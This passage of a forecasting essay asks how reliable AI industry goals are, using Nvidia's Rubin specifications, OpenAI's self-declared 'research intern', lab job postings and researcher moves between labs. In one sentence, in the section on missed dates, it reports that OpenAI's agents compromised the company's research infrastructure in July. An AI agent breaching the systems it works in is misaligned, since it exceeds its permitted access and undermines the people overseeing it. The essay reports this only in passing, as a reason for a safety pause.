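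Some projections were also wrong in the other direction. *Looking to the Future* (2016), an article on the last ITRS report, compares old projections with the chips of 2016. The industry had shrunk its circuits faster than the committees expected, but it was still using 300-millimetre wafers when they had projected sizes of up to 400.

The roadmap's tables marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, and the committees described the numbers as targets. A forecaster could therefore treat entries with a known solution as close to a schedule and the red ones as hopes. AI labs publish nothing like this for their own goals.

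The roadmap's later history also shows how a goal can appear to be met because its name has changed meaning. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reports on the successor to ITRS, run by the engineering association IEEE. By the successor's definition, the chips manufacturers were selling as "5-nanometer" belonged to the 18-nanometer generation. A bet on the arrival of 5-nanometer chips would have won or lost depending on whose definition it used.

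### Nvidia's schedule for Rubin

A single supplier's schedule is backed by fewer firms than a shared industry roadmap, but customers plan data centres around it and the supplier loses sales if it falls behind. Nvidia's Rubin generation of AI chips, which began shipping in the second half of 2026, is a useful test of such schedules because Nvidia published both dates and specifications.

Nvidia's dates for Rubin held up fairly well. The company had promised production shipments for the fall, and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the first shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, less than a fifth of its data-centre revenue. *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports an industry rumour that a memory shortage has pushed large-volume shipments from the end of 2026 to the first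 half of 2027. Both reports can be true, because "shipping" can mean the first racks or most of them.

The specifications changed more. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, limits how fast the chip can run a large model. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), Nvidia's target for each Rubin chip rose from 13 terabytes a second in early 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026. In September 2026, Nvidia changed the figure on its product page to 19.2 without announcing it. Archived copies place the edit between September 1 and 11, and no one reported it for at least six weeks.

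Nvidia's final memory bandwidth is 13% below its January target but 48% above its original one, so whether it missed depends on which target a forecaster recorded. It probably fell short of the January target because its suppliers could not deliver enough fast memory. Eight memory stacks running at the industry standard supply about 16 terabytes a second, so reaching the January target of 22 required memory a third faster than the standard. AMD reached 23.3 terabytes a second on its competing chip by using twelve stacks of standard-speed memory.

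A 13% shortfall hardly changes a forecast of the pace of AI, since a Rubin chip still has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the previous generation. The later parts of the schedule are less certain. In July, Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised very large deliveries of Rubin. But Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, points out that Huang did not address a rumoured delay of the next rack design, Kyber, from 2027 to 2028. Huang has since resigned, and UDN reports doubts in the industry about whether the 2028 generation will keep its planned specifications. Those doubts are reasonable, since Google's robotics purchases lost direction after the executive behind them left.

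### OpenAI's research intern

A lab's own capability goal has the weakest support, because no supplier builds to it and nobody outside the lab can check it by inspecting a product. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two such goals in a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

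The wording varied from the beginning. In a post on X, Altman called these internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and added that OpenAI might "totally fail." The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly. According to Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Pachocki described the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects on its own. Harvey also notes that on the day of the livestream, OpenAI completed its conversion to a new corporate structure, which lets it raise far more capital. The company therefore had investors to impress.

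On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a number of GPUs or a required speed-up.

Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels.

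The most widely quoted figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, measures how long agents run. Four agents running for six hours each log 24 agent-hours, or three eight-hour workdays, even if the researcher discards everything three of them produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as three days of research output, but it does not measure output.

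Later figures confirm that agents' running time can grow much faster than their competence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that by October the average researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

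When OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents were failing most four-to-eight-hour tasks unless someone stepped in, and the definition covers tasks of a few days. The declaration is compatible with those failures because the definition allows human direction. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

Requiring agents to succeed 80% of the time is a stricter standard and gives a very different answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI's data to estimate that its agents meet this standard on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting the figure upward for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The estimate depends on which jobs researchers delegate. People give harder jobs to better agents, which keeps the success rate down, but the choice of jobs may also push it up. OpenAI warned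 that part of the improvement since March could come from changes in what researchers delegate.

Gear Live (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own verdict. The claim is probably true by OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI might well have announced success with a weaker system. Suppose the chance of an announcement was 95% if the system could pass a strict outside test and 60% if it could not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a forecaster's probability that the system could pass from 50% to 61%.

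The November report is better evidence because some of it is unflattering. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae also reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that only wanted to claim success would have had little reason to publish either finding.

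### Goals that slipped

OpenAI's intern arrived in the month Altman had named. Other dated goals in the industry have slipped. xAI missed Elon Musk's end-of-2024 deadline for Grok 3. OpenAI announced an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, in March 2025 and then postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests. Anthropic moved the start of a pretraining run, as described in the discussion of its prospectus.

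In a fourth case, Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. These evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge.

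| Goal | Original date | Outcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok 3 | End of 2024 | Released February 2025 | The date |
| OpenAI releases an open-weight model | Early summer 2025 | Released August 2025 | The date |
| Anthropic starts its next pretraining run | November 2026 | Moved to January 2027 | The date |
| Nvidia ships Rubin at 22 terabytes a second | Second half of 2026 | Shipped at 19.2 | The specification |
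| OpenAI gives evaluators employee-level access | None given | Partial access, November 2026 | The terms |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | September 2026 | Declared met, September 2026 | The GPU requirement went unmentioned |

The company is late on goals that outsiders can verify, such as a model release, but when it has more control over what counts, it tends to keep the date and change the content. Six cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and four of them are in the table because something slipped. Still, the pattern is a reason to be suspicious when a company meets a loosely worded goal exactly on time.

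A missed date is also weak evidence of technical failure. OpenAI's second postponement and Anthropic's delay were both for safety or security, and such delays may become more common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes an essay in which Pachocki hopes labs will routinely and voluntarily slow down until they share safety standards. But a pause may not delay a release by much. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

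### How to score an announced goal

A forecaster who wants to use company goals as evidence needs a record of how they turned out, and a company's own summary is not a good enough record. Four steps make the scoring fair:

1. Save the exact wording on the day of the announcement, with its date and an archived copy of the page. If executives use several versions, as Altman and Pachocki did, save all of them and choose the most specific one for scoring.
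2. Fix the test in advance. A usable test names the kind of task, its length, the success rate and how much human help is allowed.
3. Name an outside grader who can get the necessary access. If nobody can, score the goal as "announced as met" and keep it apart from goals that an outsider has confirmed.
4. Check the page every month or so and count silent revisions. Score the original wording, and treat the revised version as a new goal with its own date.

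ITRS revised its clock-speed forecast openly and explained why in a note, which makes the revision useful information. Nvidia's edit should count against the company, and it was also incomplete. On the page for its eight-chip server, the per-chip table still listed 22 terabytes a second, while the system totals implied about 16 per chip.

Over time, a company's record of met and missed goals gives a base rate. If a company has met 3 of its 8 dated goals as originally worded, the simple estimate for the next one is 38%. With so few cases, it is safer to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (3 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 40%. This adjustment matters most for short records. A company that has met its only goal gets 67% instead of 100%. The record must include every dated goal the company has set, because a list of only famous failures would make any company look unreliable.

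OpenAI's March 2028 goal is a good one to start with, because there is still time to choose a test for it. Altman has left the definition open. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes him as saying that the aim was to have a true automated AI researcher by then "and define what that means." One possible test would use 40 unpublished research projects, chosen by outsiders, that each took a skilled team at least a month. The system would pass if it produced results of similar quality on at least half of them, with no human help after the initial instructions.

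METR would be a natural grader of OpenAI's progress toward an automated researcher, since it has already worked inside Anthropic and now has an agreement with OpenAI. But according to thezvi's account, the first assessments at OpenAI cover alignment and safeguards, so nobody outside the company currently has the job of grading that progress. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

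A reasonable estimate is a 70% chance that OpenAI will declare its 2028 goal met by the end of March that year. The unaided success rate on longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and OpenAI will decide what counts as meeting the goal. The main risk to this forecast is a slowdown for safety reasons. The chance that an outside evaluator will have confirmed by then that the goal was met, using a test fixed beforehand, is closer to 25%, mainly because it is doubtful that anyone will run such a test in time.

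### What labs were hiring for in March 2026

Companies write roadmaps partly to impress people, but a job posting has to describe the work well enough for the right people to apply. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used this to look for clues about strategy. They collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026 and sorted them by type.

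| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which technical roles that help customers use AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Of which technical roles that help customers use AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. Denain and Hutcheson take the growth in technical support roles as a sign that customers were struggling to make full use of the products.

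The more specific postings hinted at what the labs were building. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build camera software for a portable, battery-powered product and one for running AI models on the device itself. Two of the openings were in Singapore, which suggested that manufacturing was getting closer. DeepMind had two openings for smart glasses. Both companies were hiring for robotics, with seven roles at OpenAI and nine at DeepMind.

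OpenAI also had 21 openings for designing its own chips, while Anthropic had none. Those 21 were 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, only about 50 of them in research. Anthropic was instead hiring people to oversee the outside firms that design and build its data centres. It was also recruiting for teams that build training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks by reinforcement learning. xAI had 27 openings for people to label data, work that other labs mostly buy from contractors.

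Denain and Hutcheson caution that a posting shows a role a company is trying to fill, but not how many people already do that work. Twenty openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. They consider postings most informative about new bets, because for existing products it is often unclear whether a role is for a new feature or for maintenance.

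### Which readings held up

Events since March have weakly supported some of these readings. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman hinted at new hardware around OpenAI's developer conference in September, which fits the device postings. But OpenAI's plan to make a device was already public, because it had bought io, the hardware startup of former Apple designer Jony Ive, in May 2025. It had also announced its chip project with Broadcom in October 2025. The postings added details, such as the camera, that nobody can check until the product is on sale.

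Anthropic's postings for roles in training environments look more informative in hindsight. They showed that a leading lab wanted more of this work done than its staff could do. Five months later, in August 2026, Google hired staff from Mechanize, which builds such environments. A forecaster who noticed the postings could have raised the probability that rivals would soon compete for the same skill. The postings did not help predict which startup Google would choose, or whether the environments would improve anyone's models.

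The low share of research openings at OpenAI was a poor guide to whether the company was still adding researchers. OpenAI disclosed in its November report that the human effort recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires. Postings can miss such growth because a lab can recruit researchers privately or get them through a license-and-hire deal that never appears on its careers page.

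### Would falling research hiring mean that AI is doing the research?

If AI agents can do the work of a research intern, a lab might need fewer junior researchers, and outsiders might first see this on its careers page. The March study gives research shares for only one date, so it cannot show such a change. Even a falling share would be weak evidence. If a lab went from 20 research openings out of 100 to 30 out of 300 a year later, its research share would fall from 20% to 10% even though its research openings had risen by half.

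A fall in the actual number of research openings would be more interesting, but it has several other possible causes. A lab that lacks the chips to run more experiments gains little from hiring more researchers. A company preparing to sell shares may hold down its payroll. Managers may also stop advertising jobs and approach people directly, particularly for senior posts, where the candidates are well known.

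Automation could even increase research hiring. If agents make each researcher more productive, another researcher is worth more to the lab, at least as long as people still have to choose the problems and check the results. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to staff, a team of ten willing to shrink to six must think the agents raise its output by at least two-thirds. The answer was hypothetical, but it shows how highly researchers value the tools. A manager might take it as a reason to hire fewer people or more.

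If a lab's job openings fell, the order in which different kinds of jobs declined would be more informative than the size of the drop. Automation should first reduce openings for work that agents already do well, such as monitoring training runs, and last for work where they often fail, such as writing code for serving models. A shortage of chips or money would probably reduce both. Automation would also be a more likely explanation if the lab's computing power and number of experiments kept growing while its research openings shrank.

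A drop in research openings is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is replacing junior researchers. Suppose that openings would fall at 60% of labs where this was happening and at 45% of other labs. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so seeing a drop would raise a 30% estimate that a lab is replacing junior researchers to 36%. The labs' own figures on what their agents can do unaided deserve more weight, even though the labs grade themselves.

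## Whether researchers' moves predict which lab advances

When a well-known researcher changes labs, commentators usually predict that the new lab will rise and the old one will fall. A rival prediction is that frequent moves should pull the labs closer together, because researchers take their know-how with them while it also remains with their former colleagues and in the code they leave behind. Testing either prediction requires a record of who moved and when, and nobody has a complete one.

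### Three incomplete records

Author lists and model credits are a better guide to whose work went into a model than a list of current staff. In September 2024, OpenAI listed Ilya Sutskever as a foundational contributor to o1, its first reasoning model, months after he had left to start another company. But labs publish credits only when the model comes out, and it is hard to tell from a long list who contributed most. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors.

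Employment databases cover far more people. They collect profiles from professional networking sites, where workers enter their own job titles and dates, so a researcher who never updates a profile never appears to move. Studies using these databases usually identify AI workers by keyword search, which causes mistakes. "CV" can mean computer vision but more often means curriculum vitae, and the French "j'ai" ("I have") contains "ai". Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, started from about 460 million US job records and had to remove 135,550 people, about 9.5% of those their search had found.

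Press reports are the quickest but least complete record of researchers' moves. In August 2026, the researcher Luke Metz left OpenAI for Meta. Fried (2026) confirmed the move through an unnamed source in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, after an anonymous account on X had posted it. Reporters may never hear about moves by less famous researchers.

Two counts of the reported moves between frontier labs show how unreliable such totals are. Keenable, a company whose software compiles reports from web searches, produced both within nine days of each other. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) lists 68 moves from January 2025 to August 20, 2026, while *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* (2026) lists 32 for almost the same period. The two nearly agree on moves from OpenAI to Meta, with 13 and 11, but not on moves from Google DeepMind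 to Meta, with 13 and 5. They also support opposite conclusions, since the longer list has 18 people leaving Meta while the shorter one presents Meta as the place where talent ends up. A forecast based on such a count could reverse if someone repeated the search a week later.

### A company's place in the flow of AI workers

A very large sample might compensate for thin press coverage of researchers' moves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It labels a job as AI-related if the title or description contains any of 213 terms, and counts a move whenever someone leaves an AI-related job for a different parent company. For each year from 2010 to 2022, it draws separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, with companies as points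 and arrows showing how many people moved between them.

Their measure of a company's position is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from companies that themselves score highly:

score of A = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × sum over every company B of (score of B × share of B's departing AI workers who join A)

N is the number of companies in the network. In an invented example, a central company with a score of 0.20 loses ten AI workers, and five of them join lab L. That adds 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.085 to L's score. An obscure company with a score of 0.02 also loses ten workers, and all ten join lab M. That adds 0.85 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.017 to M's score, so L gains five times as much from five hires as M does from ten.

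Li and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years and controlled for its assets, cash, and the sizes of its AI and other workforces. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of PageRank was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year. Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. The link to earnings was weaker, at 1.3%, and they would have seen a link at least that strong about 8% of the time if none existed.

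They also matched each of 139 companies that rose sharply in the ranking between 2013 and 2019 with a similar company that had not. In the following years, the companies that rose were worth about 10% more than their matches, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 21%.

These results concern what investors will pay, not what a company's models can do. Good prospects attract both investors and job applicants, so the hires may not have caused the rise in value, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The sample includes only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US companies in the network in 2022, but none of them trains frontier models. General Motors probably owed its place partly to its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. The network ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, because the database misses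 too many later moves.

AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, with the top tenth of recipients' share of arrivals rising from 56% to 73%. But in the United States, only about 73% of the most central tenth of companies in the network for AI workers kept that status from one year to the next, compared with about 90% in the network for all other workers. A company that leads in AI hiring this year is therefore less likely to lead next year than the concentration suggests.

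### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A direct test compares labs' rankings before and after researchers moved. Most of the rankings below use an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index, described in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, averages nine sets of tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

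Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests in its index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. When it introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the best score dropped from 73 to 50 although the models had not changed, according to The Decoder. Comparing two labs' scores on the same day is safer, though a gap of a point or two may mean little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. Indexes also disagree. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's index in first place in February 2026, but Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* puts it third at release on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

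The time between a researcher's work and a model's release matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so at least four months passed between the newest training text and the release. The decisions about how to train the model came earlier still, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits it to years of research. A new hire can improve the later stages of training sooner, but for someone who works on pretraining, nine to eighteen months between joining a lab and affecting its public ranking is a reasonable guess.

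### OpenAI after the departures of 2024

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations, and OpenAI has the most connections on the map. OpenAI lost much of its technical leadership in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling very capable AI, left for Anthropic in May, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, left at about the same time. John Schulman, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which recruited several people who had led the final training stages of GPT-4o.

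OpenAI's lead shrank in 2025 but did not disappear. If researchers took a lab's lead with them when they left, OpenAI should have fallen behind. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) ranks OpenAI's o4-mini first, just ahead of models from Google and xAI. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, one point ahead of Anthropic's best model and two ahead of Google's.

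OpenAI's lead was also shrinking before Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place on Epoch AI's index for longer than any other model. But by March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had passed it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, and that much computing power could hide the effect of losing many good researchers. Some of the 2025 models still contained the departed researchers' work, as the o1 credits show. But most of those researchers had been gone for more than a year when GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so its first place is more useful evidence, and it counts against the idea that OpenAI's lead depended on them.

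The labs that gained these people did not all benefit. Thinking Machines had as much experience of training GPT-4o as anyone outside OpenAI, and Fletcher and Khan thought this concentration of knowledge might speed up its progress. But three of the group, including Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng, who left in July, was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the company's Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20. The model is small and built for efficiency, so the score doesn't measure the team's ability, but Thinking Machines has not yet led the index with a larger model. Its infrastructure deal with Nvidia came only in March 2026.

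### Meta after its 2025 recruitment

Meta is the best case for the view that hiring changes a lab's position. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, trailed the best models from OpenAI and Google by a wide margin. That summer Meta paid billions for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of Meta's AI work. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, offering some of them very large pay packages, for a new group that became Meta Superintelligence Labs.

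The results took about a year to show. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 51 on its index in July 2026, nine points behind the leader. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was also nine points behind in October, with a score of 50 on a newer version of the index. On Artificial Analysis's test of office work, Muse Wonder Full came second with 1857 points, against 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two were level, since each score has a margin of about 25 points.

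Computing power explains part of this. Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion the year before. But Meta already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it built Llama 4, and it fell behind anyway. That makes the new staff, together with the new management that arrived at the same time, a more plausible cause here than in most cases. The delay of about a year also fits the time needed to train a new family of models. Still, companies usually start hiring campaigns when they are doing badly, and some struggling companies recover without one.

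The hires brought Meta closer to the leaders, but it has not passed them in index scores. This is what we would expect if new staff mostly bring knowledge of what rival labs already do.

Axios reports that some of Meta's recruits have since left, several soon after arriving. Wang and colleagues also cite Meta's cut of more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025 as a sign that having top researchers does not guarantee that a company can use them. The timing of departures can mislead forecasters who treat them as a sign of decline. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch, a highly paid recruit from Thinking Machines, put off leaving until Meta had launched its new Muse models in September. If other researchers also wait for a launch, departures will cluster just after a lab's models improve, and any damage will not show until the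 next generation of models, which for Meta probably means 2027.

### Google DeepMind after June 2026

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and helped lead the Gemini models, announced on June 18 that he was moving to OpenAI, less than two years after Google paid to bring him back from Character.AI. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold and shared a Nobel Prize for it, said he would join Anthropic.

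Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% to 6% on June 22 after the news, though market reports also blamed worries about AI spending. In Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*, Hassabis responded that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. The article's writer added that such departures often hurt a company's public relations more than its research.

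Google's situation worsened in August. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis was handing over the running of DeepMind, and that the remaining two Gemini co-leads were leaving to found a startup, Discovery Loop, with two other senior engineers. Google had named the person in charge of Gemini 4 the same day. The table shows these events alongside Google's position on the index. The August figure comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and the October one from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

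| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro takes first place, four points ahead | FutureSearch |
| June 18 | Shazeer announces his move, and Jumper's follows two days later | Search Engine Journal; Axios |
| August 5 | Hassabis hands over DeepMind and both Gemini co-leads leave | Constantin |
| August | Google's best models are about 15 points behind the leader | FutureSearch |
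| October | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place with 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57 | Tom's Hardware |

Neither Google's apparent decline in August nor its apparent recovery in October shows whether the June departures were the start of a decline. Google was already slipping before Shazeer left, and in May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "a bit behind" on coding agents. On June 16, two days before Shazeer's announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index to give more weight to multi-step tasks, which probably hurt Google further. Google's falling position may have contributed to the departures, since researchers care about working for a lab that might win.

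The gap in August mostly reflected the timing of releases. Google's best models that summer were Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and smaller, faster models, while its rivals had released several stronger models since. FutureSearch noted in August that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both taken first place on release. A forecaster who relied on that precedent and ignored the resignations would have predicted October correctly.

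But Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is no evidence that the losses were harmless. Google released it four months after Shazeer left and less than three months after the co-leads did, so much of the work must have happened while they were there. Carbon also led by only one point, and that lead may have depended on how the index treats wrong answers. Five percent of the score rewards a model for admitting ignorance instead of guessing, and Tom's Hardware reports that Carbon beat its rivals, often by wide margins, on the test that supplies this component. Guessing 20 percentage points less often than a rival adds one point to a model's score.

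Google also has an advantage in computing power. Li and colleagues cite Alphabet's plan to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and Google designs its own AI chips. Departures are therefore less likely to stop the company from training very large models. But Google had the same advantage in August, when it was about 15 points behind, and in October, when it was first, so computing power does not explain the change.

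So far, the effect on the labs that gained researchers is just as hard to see. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but its knowledge cutoff is in April, two months before Shazeer announced the move to OpenAI, so crediting Shazeer for the result would be wrong. Jumper planned to take time off before starting at Anthropic. Jumper's best-known work is on proteins, so that move is more relevant to forecasts of Anthropic's progress in biology than to its place on a general index.

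### The rival prediction, that moves spread know-how

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, star researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. A lab can copy a published method, but it is harder to learn from a paper which variations failed. A researcher who saw those failures can describe them to a new employer in an afternoon. The old employer still has the code, the records and the rest of the team.

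The two predictions therefore differ about the lab that people leave. If talent carries a lead, that lab should fall as the new one rises, but if moves mainly spread know-how, it should stay where it was while the new one catches up. OpenAI's record fits the second pattern better. OpenAI was still first in January 2026, after losing its leaders in 2024 and a further group to Meta in 2025, and by the following summer Meta had narrowed the gap.

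An older example is the founding of Anthropic by eleven people who left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. One of them, Jared Kaplan, had led research there on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Fletcher and Khan point out that both companies then planned their models around the same research. OpenAI still released ChatGPT and GPT-4 after the group left and kept its lead for years, while Anthropic became a serious competitor.

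*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 law article, cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can stop people from passing on specific documents, but people still know how to do the work when they change jobs. Courts in California, where most American labs are, will not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

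Wang and colleagues tried to measure the effect for ordinary companies. For each company, they calculated the average share of staff working on AI at the firms its AI recruits came from. If a company took six of its ten AI recruits from a firm where 10% of staff worked on AI, and four from a firm where 1% did, its figure would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. Companies with higher figures sold more than others with the same capital, materials and staff. Wang and colleagues put the contribution at about 0.5% of output. Studies of ordinary computing staff had found 2% to 3%, but there were about ten times as many computing staff as AI workers, so AI workers seem to spread more know-how per person.

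They also report that the benefit came almost entirely from hiring out of "flat" companies or ones that experiment a lot. Their measure of flatness is doubtful because it divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, of which they count at most twelve. A company with 100,000 staff and twelve levels scores 8,333, while one with 100 staff and four levels scores 25. The result may simply show that recruits from big companies are valuable. Like the study of talent networks, this study measures the sales of listed companies, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

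Several labs have had models near the top of the rankings since January 2026, as the know-how argument predicts. In mid-July the three best models came from three different labs and scored within three points of each other on the index. Six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June. In October the top three models were again close, within two points of each other.

Moves between labs are only one possible reason. Labs also read the same papers, buy similar chips and study each other's released models. Beijing's Moonshot AI took third place in July with Kimi K3 without a hiring campaign like Meta's. Still, it is hard to find a lab unaffected by such moves, since Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google and Facebook as a doctoral student. Six weeks is also too short for hiring to have lifted four labs above 50, which they reached by releasing models they had been working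 on for months.

Some knowledge is hard to transfer between labs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists the kinds that a frontier company may be able to keep, including proprietary data, secret algorithms and techniques that work only with the firm's own combination of models and hardware. A researcher who joins a rival can describe such a technique, but the rival may have to rebuild much of its training software to use it. The paper predicts that smaller developers will catch up more slowly if leaders share less, but will still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. Public rankings may also make the labs look closer in capability than they are, because the labs hold back models stronger than the ones they sell.

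Nobody has yet compared labs that recruited from the leader with similar labs that did not, to see whether the first group closed the gap faster. That comparison would measure how much of the narrowing comes from hiring, but with about ten frontier labs and unreliable counts of moves, any answer would be very uncertain.

### How far a departure should move a forecast

Well-known researchers change labs so often that a single departure is weak evidence of how a lab will do. Suppose 90% of the labs that missed first place over the next year had recently lost a famous researcher, compared with 80% of those that reached it. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a departure would raise a 20% estimate of missing first place to 22%.

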